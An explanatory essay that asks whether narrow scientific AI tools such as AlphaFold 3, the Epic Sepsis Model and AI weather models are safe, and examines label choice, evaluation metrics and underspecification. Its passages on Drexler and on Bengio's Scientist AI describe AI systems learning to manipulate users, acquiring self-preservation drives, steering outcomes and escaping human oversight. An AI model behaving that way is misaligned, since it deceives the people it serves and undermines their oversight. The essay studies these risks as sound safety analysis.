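# Does Narrowness Make Scientific AI Tools Safe and Trustworthy?

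## What a narrow scientific tool is and how it is judged

A narrow scientific tool is an AI system built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shape of a protein, a patient's risk of an illness or next week's weather. It returns an output for a person or another program to use, and it does not pursue aims in the world. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. Many people regard narrow tools as the safe branch of AI because a system with a clear objective and no goals of its own seems unlikely to cause the problems they fear from general systems. Critics answer that much of the trouble starts earlier, in the gap between what people want and what they can measure. Both sides use "narrow" and "safe" in several senses, and a good part of their disagreement comes from this difference in meaning.

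Most of the evidence comes from structural biology, medicine and weather forecasting, and three tools recur in it.

AlphaFold 3 predicts how a protein and the molecules bound to it fit together in three dimensions. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model, which comes from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. It handles small molecules, ions, DNA and RNA as well as proteins. Biologists call such models co-folding models.

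The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first.

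AI weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere, predict its state some hours later, and repeat the step until they have a forecast for the next week or two. They use patterns learned from past weather, whereas traditional models solve physics equations. The best AI models now match or beat traditional ones. One AI model, WeatherNext, produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), and the US National Hurricane Center uses it.

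### Four things called narrowness

People who call a tool narrow may mean that it does one task, gives one kind of output, has no autonomy, or was trained on limited data. The Epic model is narrow in all four ways, which may be why these meanings are so easily confused. Other systems are narrow in some of these ways but not others.

| System | One task | One kind of output | No autonomy | Limited training data |
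|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech transcriber | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: many voices and subjects |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No: it picks moves in order to win | Yes |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The most common test of narrowness is the number of tasks a tool performs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the risks of general-purpose AI, excludes narrow AI from its scope. It defines narrow AI as trained for a specific task and having correspondingly limited knowledge, which combines two of the four meanings. European law also ultimately depends on the number of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations,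 ten times the threshold at which a language-generating model normally counts as general-purpose. The transcription model does not count as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines treat a weather model of the same size the same way, so a narrow tool can be large.

It is hard to judge how narrow a tool is by counting its tasks. AlphaFold 3 only predicts structures, but it does so for most of the kinds of molecule found in a cell. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "narrow" loses its meaning if "language" can count as a single domain. It proposes classifying systems by who does the adapting, and counts a system as narrow when people have to tune it to each new job. By that standard most large language models are narrow too, which is not how people ordinarily use the word. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh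 and Gabriel (2025) instead grade the generality of agents on a five-level scale, with the top level covering every cognitive task that humans perform.

The kind of output a system produces is easier to check, but it is at best a rough guide to how narrow the system is. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that some policy definitions separate systems that generate content from systems that make predictions. A language model produces only text, but people use it to write contracts, debug software and plan holidays. The European Commission explains that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output allows such a wide range of uses.

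Autonomy depends less on the model than on what people connect it to. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026), a framework for medical AI, grades autonomy in six levels and lists it separately from the scope of the task. At level 1 the AI recommends and a human makes every decision; at level 5 no human takes part. A hospital that set the Epic score to order antibiotics automatically would raise its autonomy level without changing the model.

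Training data can be limited in scope but large in volume. Developers train most AI weather models on ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. All ten models compared in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) use ERA5 as their main source, generally from about 1979 to some year between 2015 and 2020. Google DeepMind trained WeatherNext on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and a catalogue of nearly 5,000 storms. Even so, the data cover only a few decades and include few examples of the rarest events.

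Arguments that narrow tools are safe rely mainly on the tools' lack of autonomy. A limited range of training data is not a reason to think a tool is safe, because it makes the tool more likely to eventually receive an input unlike anything in its training.

### From a purpose to an objective

Suppose a hospital's doctors want to identify patients who are developing sepsis while treatment can still help, ideally before the doctors would have noticed it themselves. To build a model for this, developers have to replace that goal with things a computer can process, and each replacement can differ from what the doctors want. The first version of the Epic sepsis model illustrates this.

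Developers label each past case with the answer the model should learn to predict. Hospital records do not show when sepsis began. Karandeep Singh, whose team tested Epic's sepsis model, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. But billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. If every doctor overlooked a patient's sepsis, that patient could enter the training data as someone without sepsis, even though an alarm is meant to catch such cases.

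Better labels narrow this gap but don't close it. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. A clinician's suspicion appears in the records only through their orders, so the team had to infer it from a body-fluid culture together with antibiotics. Septic patients who received neither are still not counted.

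A milder form of the same thing happens in weather forecasting. A reanalysis is a very good estimate of past weather, but a model trained only on reanalysis data inherits its biases, as Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* points out. The newer model it describes also trains on weather station readings and satellite estimates of rainfall.

After the label comes the objective, the quantity that training makes as good as possible. Epic's first version is a penalised logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability. In its standard form, training looks for the weights *w* that minimise

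$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda R(w)$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability for case *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the label is sepsis and 0 otherwise. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the size of the weights and keeps the model from fitting noise. Confident mistakes add much more to the sum than confident correct predictions. Before averaging, a patient with the sepsis label adds about 0.1 if the predicted probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

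The score doesn't measure whether the model gives doctors a useful early warning, which is the reason for building it. It doesn't account for how much time is left to treat the patient or whether a doctor had already noticed the illness. A correct prediction for a patient already on antibiotics raises the score as much as one for a patient nobody is worried about, and it is much easier to make. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, and Wong and colleagues list this among the likely causes of its poor results elsewhere.

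### From a test score to a decision

Developers then test the model on a benchmark, a set of cases with known labels that they use for scoring and comparison. For a model that estimates risk, the main figure reported is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose a model gives two patients with sepsis scores of 80 and 40, and three patients without it scores of 70, 30 and 10. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

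AUROC measures how well a tool ranks patients. An alarm also needs a threshold, and judging its performance at that threshold requires other measures. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. The alarm goes off for 120 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that set off the alarm: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not set it off: 860 of 950, or about 91%.
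- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct: 30 of 120, or 25%.

Suppose the same tool is used at a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will flag about 100 of every 1,000 patients, and about 6 of those flagged will have sepsis. Its positive predictive value falls from 25% to 6% solely because sepsis is less common there.

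Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should fall ill; if only 10 do, the model overestimates risk. AUROC cannot detect this because it measures only how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a test of two models of heart-disease risk on 2 million British patients. The models' AUROCs were practically equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

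A benchmark can also fail to match a tool's purpose because of what it counts as one case. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Evaluators can judge each hospital stay as a whole, or they can judge every score by whether sepsis followed soon after. Wong and colleagues did both for the second version, and at the University of Michigan they found an AUROC of 0.82 per stay and 0.75 per score with a four-hour window. Both figures are valid, but the first suits a hospital that wants a watch list, while the second is probably more useful to a nurse who has to answer each alarm.

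The last step is the decision someone makes based on the output. To judge this step, *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold clinicians would actually use. A threshold that works well in one place may work poorly in another. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases with Epic's second version ranged from 14 to 37. A correct alarm also doesn't help if it arrives after the doctor has acted, or if staff have stopped checking alarms because so many were false.

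Decisions prompted by a tool can also affect the labels used to judge it. A doctor who sees an alarm may order a culture and antibiotics. Sepsis-3 infers a suspected infection from those orders, so the alarm can help produce the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues say this may have inflated the accuracy measured in their own study. They think the effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the first version.

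### Aligned, safe, trustworthy

Alignment, in its basic sense, means that a system pursues or produces what its makers and users intend. The definition includes "produces" so that it covers tools. A sepsis score, for example, has no goals that could conflict with a doctor's, but it can still measure something other than what the doctor wanted to find.

A tool is safe if it does not cause serious harm, and trustworthy if people are justified in relying on it. When the four health systems moved to Epic's second version, they left the first one running in the background, where it triggered no alarms. A tool used this way is very safe even if it scores patients poorly, but that is no reason to believe its scores. Conversely, a model that predicts very accurately how poisonous a chemical is could be trustworthy but unsafe. A toxicologist would have good reason to rely on it, but its correct predictions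 could also help a poisoner.

Whether reliance is justified also depends on the use. A forecaster may be right to rely on a weather model for a storm's path tomorrow but not for the storm's strength ten days from now.

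## The case that narrow tools are the safe kind of AI

People defend narrow tools on three grounds: the tools have no goals, their reach is limited, and engineers can test them. Some defenders think that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity, while others think such talk lets AI companies avoid answering for the harm they already cause. Nearly all of them started from a worry about general AI and brought in narrow tools as a contrast, so they say more about what the tools will not do than about how well the tools work.

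### No goals

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype, argued about whether a very powerful AI would have to be dangerous. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), they discuss Karnofsky's idea for a two-line program. One line predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action, and the other prints the prediction. A year later he turned the idea into an objection to the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build superintelligent AI with "friendly" goals. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), reproduces the objection in full.

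His example is Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky calls this a tool and contrasts it with an agent. Both begin with the same calculation. Given some data *D*, they find the action *A* that gives the highest value of some parameter *P*:

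$$A^{*}=\arg\max_{A}\,P(A,D)$$

A tool then displays *A\** with its likely effects and the runners-up, while an agent carries *A\** out. Karnofsky says that in most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, so they can choose to have the software display the result instead of acting on it. IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

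The program is safer because it does not score its effect on the user. Google Maps searches for the best route, and misleading the driver would not improve any number it computes. Karnofsky considers it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. He also argues that a tool would not do something dangerous to get better data, because it takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting them and leave the rest to people.

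Karnofsky argued that general AI could be a tool, and he used ordinary software as evidence. Critics can dispute the inference from ordinary software to general AI, but the argument doesn't depend on that inference when it is applied to existing tools. The Epic Sepsis Model computes and displays a score, and a weather model computes a forecast. The argument still assumes that training on a narrow task produces no goal-directed planning inside the model, which needs to be tested experimentally.

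He admitted that a tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. In the exchange with Tallinn, he also agreed that a powerful enough predictor would be "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. Tallinn added that anyone could turn it into an agent by attaching a simple program that queried it and acted on the answers.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, extended the idea from single programs to AI development as a whole. He objected that researchers had modelled advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker, a single mind with its own aims. He proposed looking at what developers produce, which is mostly services, meaning systems that perform tasks such as translation. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and a large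 enough collection of services could match a superintelligence, including at developing new services, without a single agent in charge.

For Drexler, a safe service has a narrow task but may be trained on broad data. A translation system, for example, can translate better by drawing on broad knowledge of the world, and its task is still translation.

Drexler's point about advice bears most directly on scientific tools. Suppose developers train an advisory system on how well things turn out for its clients. The system can score well by giving good advice, but also by giving advice that clients find hard to refuse, so training favours manipulation. If developers instead train it to predict the outcome of each of several actions a client could take, its score no longer depends on whether the client finds the advice persuasive. He warns that competition between companies may favour appealing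 messages anyway. He also devotes a chapter to the risks of AI services, which could empower bad actors, produce addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most formal version of the argument. It traces the danger of current AI to the way developers train it. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Further training then rewards the answers that human evaluators prefer, which favours answers that influence people.

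Their proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining broad starting assumptions with all the training data. To keep the predictor from repeating what people say, the design treats most text as a record of who said what. For example, it treats as fact that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim, and the predictor estimates the probability that the claim is true.

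The central requirement, called consequence-invariance, is that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor for what happens in the world when people use its answers. The predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. For instance, developers could penalise it for misjudging how likely a bank run is, but not for causing one. Even choosing between saved versions of the model by how well each did after release would break the rule. Observations made after release can go into the data for a later model, but only as ordinary records.

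To define this mathematically, imagine relabelling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Call the relabelling *σ*, the predictor *Q* and the training objective *J*. The objective is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling and every predictor,

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

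The objective cannot give a predictor a better score for bringing about one future rather than another that was equally likely at the start. Bengio and colleagues require each training update to have the same symmetry, and they prove that the ideal posterior has it.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line, where the published forecast affects the odds of each move. A predictor could in principle push the marker towards +5 by raising the odds of "right" whenever the marker is below 5 and of "left" whenever it is above. But swapping left and right turns +5 into −5, and a consequence-invariant predictor has to pull equally towards both points, so it cannot steer the marker to +5 from every position. They point out that this symmetry does not rule out steering towards 0, because 0 stays in the same place when left and right are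 swapped.

Because training starts from random settings, it might produce a harmful predictor by chance, even without a reward for steering. The design therefore includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail still raises those odds beyond a set limit. To cause the harms they have in mind, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way, because a single bad answer is not enough.

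Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare this might be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Independence is a very generous assumption, since one flaw in what a network has learned could produce thousands of similar errors. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that such predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors happened to be ones that barely affect the training objective.

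The theorem itself is short. Sort the possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, overall, from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C\times R$$

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any band, and training multiplied that share by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, and the safety case depends on a set of assumptions:

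- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band, so *R* is small.
- Training does not concentrate on them by accident, so *C* is small. Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect this, because no part of the training signal points towards them.
- Nobody has chosen the starting assumptions or the data in order to steer the predictor towards harm.
- A guardrail that used the ideal posterior would itself keep the risk within the limit.

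Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect *R* and *C* to be small, but they cannot compute either directly. A search could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not establish it. The design is also incomplete. For example, they specify what sorting text into facts and claims must achieve, but they do not supply an algorithm for it.

The guarantee covers only misalignment that arises within the predictor. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or people deliberately using an honest predictor to cause harm. It also defines safety relative to the ideal posterior, which may itself fail to reflect a hazard if the data contain too little about it.

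This predictor has no goals, but it accepts statements on any subject, in natural language, mathematics or code, so it is not narrow. If the argument works, a system can be general without having goals, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a system for being narrow.

Narrow scientific tools get much of the same benefit with far less effort. Developers usually train a weather model to minimise its error on past weather, regardless of whether its forecasts lead anyone to evacuate. A sepsis model trained on old hospital records is similar. But the theorem is a poor match for the ways such tools can fail. It bounds coordinated deception, and a program that outputs one number per patient has little scope for that. The obvious way for such a program to do harm is through unintentional errors, which the theorem doesn't cover.

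Applied strictly, the rule could interfere with good medicine. A hospital with two sepsis models would want to keep whichever saves more patients, and that means selecting a predictor for its consequences. The danger in doing so is probably negligible with a simple risk score. The rule makes more sense for a system capable enough to find unexpected ways of influencing people.

### Limited reach

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, judges a system's safety by how much it could do and does not require it to lack goals. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he considers a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence (or capability). He argues that risk rises as these properties combine and is highest when a system has all three.

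| Properties | Aguirre's example | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic |
| Generality only | A small language model | Among the least problematic |
| Intelligence only | AlphaGo | Among the least problematic |
| Generality and intelligence | An "oracle" that only answers questions | Very useful, but riskier and harder to manage |
| All three | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence | Nobody should build it for now |

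AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, shows how this differs from Karnofsky's argument. It chooses its moves in order to win, so it has a goal in at least a thin sense. Aguirre still puts it in the safest group because it is easy to control and narrow, with superhuman skill only at Go.

Limiting AI's reach is attractive partly because it seems to mean giving up so little. Aguirre thinks that people can get almost everything they want from AI without building AGI. He argues that physics already has physicists, and that they need better tools. He accepts that some benefits, such as cures for diseases, would take longer to arrive.

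He writes that calling a system a tool does not mean it is inherently safe, only that it is not inherently unsafe. He compares a chainsaw, which can kill its user but has no intentions of its own, with a pet tiger. Asked whether people can manage powerful tools, he answers "a clear...maybe". He lists several remaining dangers, including misuse by people who could not otherwise get expert help, large-scale impersonation, job losses and manipulation.

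Aguirre wants to keep a tool under control by having people make the important decisions and by having guarantees that limit what the system does by itself. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, with a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, including the average time between failures. He hopes that mathematical proofs about software will eventually supply some of them for AI, though so far such proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

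Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar position in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against an AGI race between the United States and China. He defines tool AI as any AI that stays under human control and helps people reach particular goals. His examples include the AI work that had just won a Nobel Prize, which he says could revolutionise medicine, but also self-driving cars and today's military systems. A self-driving car is an agent in the usual sense, because it takes a long series of actions to reach a destination. Tegmark cares about control, and whether a machine has goals matters little to him, since someone chased by a heat-seeking missile does not ask whether it has goals in a human sense.

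Defining tool AI as controllable makes it true by definition that people can control it, but leaves open which real systems qualify. Tegmark would settle that question with binding safety standards, strict for dangerous products and light for harmless ones, much as governments regulate fentanyl more tightly than hammers. The strictest standards would require companies to quantify the risk. He notes that regulators expect a jet engine's chance of failure to be below 0.0001% per hour and put the acceptable risk of a reactor meltdown below 0.0001% per year. A company releasing an AGI would have to offer a comparable guarantee, and in his view none can.

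The limited-reach argument is fairly convincing about the danger Aguirre and Tegmark fear most, that people will permanently lose control to a machine. No one has described a plausible way for a protein-structure model to take control from people. The argument is much weaker for everyday harm, because how many people a tool affects depends on how widely it is used. A sepsis score that hundreds of hospitals rely on affects a very large number of patients, even though its range of outputs is very limited.

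### Tasks that engineers can test

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, defend narrow systems for a different reason. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* mainly attacks the pursuit of AGI, whose ideology they trace to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They are dismissive of the fears that motivate Aguirre and Tegmark. But they also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety.

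To test a device, an engineer needs to know what will go into it, what should come out, and under what conditions it has to work. The engineer can then sample realistic cases and count the failures. If a company says its system can do anything, nobody can list the cases a test should cover, and testers can't tell people which uses to avoid. Jaiswal (2025) stresses the second problem in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build well-defined systems with a clear scope.

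Gebru expands on this in an interview with the AI Now Institute ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit. A speech recogniser should return the words a person spoke, so anyone with the recording can check the result. ChatGPT accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output. She compares the general-purpose approach to designing one vehicle to carry one person or a hundred, by land, sea or air, which no engineer would attempt. In medical imaging, she wants developers to choose a specific problem and collect suitable data for it, without claiming to have built a superhuman doctor.

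Her example of what goes wrong is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech and translates between languages. She says older speech recognisers made mistakes but did not invent whole passages. Whisper reportedly turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into a statement that he had held a "terror knife" and killed people. Doctors have used it to transcribe notes about patients, in some cases without keeping the recordings, so nobody could check what the patient had said.

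The example supports her concern about safety better than it supports the case for narrowness. Whisper transcribes and translates, which are closely related tasks, and it is far from a system for everything. It may invent passages more because of how it generates text than because of how many tasks it does, and a model that only transcribed could have the same fault. A narrow task does make the fault straightforward to find, because someone can compare the transcript with the recording, but this is no longer possible once the recording is deleted.

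A task can also sound well defined when the right answer is uncertain. People can usually agree on what a speaker said, but they find it much harder to agree on when a patient's sepsis began, as the trouble over labels for the Epic model shows. A sepsis model has a short list of inputs and one output, so it looks like the kind of system that Gebru and Torres recommend, but evaluators still have to choose a definition of sepsis before they can count its errors. Even narrow tools therefore vary in how testable they are. When a tool is testable, someone still has to test it on suitable cases, and it has to pass.

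### Safe in three senses, accurate in none

A system can look safe by one of these arguments and unsafe by another. Scientist AI would have no goals, but people could ask it about anything, so Gebru and Torres's complaint about undefined systems would seem to apply to it. AlphaGo has the goal of winning, but it only plays Go, and anyone can test it by playing against it. Tegmark's self-driving car also has a goal, reaching its destination, and its safety depends on how well people can control and test it.

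Each argument also rules out a different problem. If a tool has no goals, it will not try to deceive its users, though it may still make large errors. If its reach is limited, people can still switch it off, but a patient may already have been harmed by then. If engineers can test it, they can find out how often it fails, but the failure rate may be very high.

None of this makes a tool accurate. In the mathematics of Scientist AI, a predictor that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consequence-invariant. A sepsis model that assigned every patient a 10% risk would have no goals and very little reach, and it would be easy to test, but it would rank patients no better than guessing. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that their predictor would be accurate, but that argument applies in the limit of ever more data and computing power, and it needs further assumptions about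 how well the predictor understands language.

The other defenders do not claim that narrow tools are generally accurate. Karnofsky expected tools to get some questions wrong, and Gebru says that speech recognisers made errors long before Whisper. Aguirre adds that systems with superhuman skill at one task may have weaknesses in unusual cases because they are narrow.

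## The case that narrowness leaves the main problems in place

A tool without goals can still be wrong about a patient, and critics of the narrow-tool argument give two reasons to expect errors. Some think narrow models fail for the same reason as general ones: training keeps whatever fits the data, and the data do not determine what people meant the model to learn. Others think safety depends on the whole arrangement of tool, user and institution, so the model is the wrong thing to inspect. The first group will want a better model, whereas the second may prefer a mediocre model in a careful hospital to an excellent one that nobody checks.

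### Equal scores, different models

A machine learning problem is underspecified when many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022) that underspecification is a key reason why models with good test scores behave badly in the real world.

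A toy example shows how it can happen. A hospital trains a model to predict kidney injury from two numbers. The first, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is 1 if a blood result is abnormal and 0 if it is normal. The second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is 1 if staff took the blood at night and 0 if they took it by day. In this hospital the two numbers happen to be equal for every patient, because staff take blood at night only from the sickest. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

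$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}(x_1+x_2)+\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}(x_1-x_2)$$

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. Since *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are always equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore fits the sum of the weights to the data but leaves their difference at its random starting value. Nobody notices, because the last term is zero for every patient in the hospital, including those the developers set aside for testing.

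If the two weights only have to add up to 1, one training run might end with 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.1 and 0.9. At a second hospital, where staff take all blood by day, a patient with an abnormal result would score 0.9 on one model and 0.1 on the other. More patients from the first hospital would not help to choose between the models. Penalizing the squares of the weights would make them equal, so training runs would no longer differ by chance, but half of the score would still depend on when staff took the blood.

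*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, gives a general definition. Let *R*(*h*) be the expected error of model *h* on familiar data. The Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film about witnesses who contradict one another, contains every model whose error is within a small margin *ε* of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{h\in\mathcal{H}:R(h)\le \inf_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}R(h')+\varepsilon\}$$

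Underspecification means that two models in the Rashomon set, which fit the available data about equally well, give different answers once conditions change. *Position* separates this from the deeper problem that even unlimited data from the same instruments may fit several incompatible accounts of the underlying mechanism. Developers can shrink the Rashomon set by restricting the kinds of model they allow, but that will not tell them which mechanism is real.

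### Experiments with the random seed

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes how D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real models by changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same pictures. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test, but some of their scores on pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded pictures varied by orders of magnitude more. A copy that did well on one kind of degraded picture did not necessarily do well on another.

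The problem persisted in a larger model that had first been trained more broadly, on 300 million images. In models built on BERT, a general language model, the random seed affected how much predictions relied on associations between gender and occupation. These results support the claim that narrow and general systems share the problem.

Four of the experiments were medical:

- Models that detected eye disease caused by diabetes varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than the standard test suggested.
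- Models that recognised skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy for particular skin types depended on the seed. Laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong.
- Models that predicted acute kidney injury differed in how much they relied on hospital routine and how much on the patient's physiology.
- Genetic risk scores differed in how well they carried over from one population to another.

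The eye and skin models came from research projects, and their developers had tested them only on randomly chosen cases from the original data. They show that such a test is not enough, but they don't show that approved medical products have the same fault.

A later paper, *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the effect with clearer numbers. The team trained a small model four times, with different seeds, to grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. They measured its agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On 366 test images from the original collection, the four versions averaged 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.009. On 1,744 images from a different collection, they averaged 0.410, with a standard deviation of 0.057, about six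 times as large.

Doctors would care more about missed cases. On the new images, the four versions caught between 16% and 35% of the patients whose disease was serious enough to refer. The version that Boumeshed and colleagues had chosen as their main model was the best of the four, so a paper with a single training run would have reported a lucky result. But chance explains only a small part of the failure, because all four versions did badly on the new images and the average drop was about eight times the standard deviation between seeds.

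Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, found a similar pattern in models that predict deaths in intensive care. They trained five variants on records from an American hospital, using five seeds for each, and tested them on records from a Swiss hospital. Variation between seeds was about eight times larger on the Swiss records. The researchers also re-formed each variant's group of models 100 times from different subsets of its seeds. The same variant came out ahead every time in only 4 of 20 comparisons.

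### How far the problem extends

Randomness in training can change a diagnosis even when patients resemble those in the training data. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. Within each group of 50, the models differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In the main experiments, nearly all of them were statistically indistinguishable in overall accuracy, yet some patients' diagnoses depended on which model was used. The share of affected cases ranged from 1.2% in one set of blood-cell models to 50% in one set of breast-ultrasound models.

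The 50% figure calls for some caution because the ultrasound test had only 156 images. With so few, two models can differ a good deal before a statistical test detects the difference. A second test, which compared models case by case, found more differences in quality.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) limits the result in another way. Test scores vary between runs partly because tests contain a finite number of examples. The paper found that, after allowing for this, true error rates varied by only about 0.03 percentage points in standard training on two well-known image collections. Larger differences appeared when the data changed, and some fine-tuned versions of a large BERT model differed by more than 15% on the same test.

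The tiny variation in average error is compatible with the conflicting diagnoses that Lockfisch and colleagues report, because two models can each be wrong about 10% of patients without being wrong about the same ones. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a mathematical result that well-calibrated groups of models are expected to disagree about as often as they are wrong. More accurate models should therefore disagree less, and they did in the paper's experiments.

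The training data matter too. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests built around real changes in data, gives developers several sources to train on and a separate set of unfamiliar cases for choosing a model. Across its tests, excluding two with small subgroups, the average standard deviation was 2.0% on familiar data and 2.6% on unfamiliar data, a much smaller gap than in the medical examples. The paper suggests the extra sources may be the reason.

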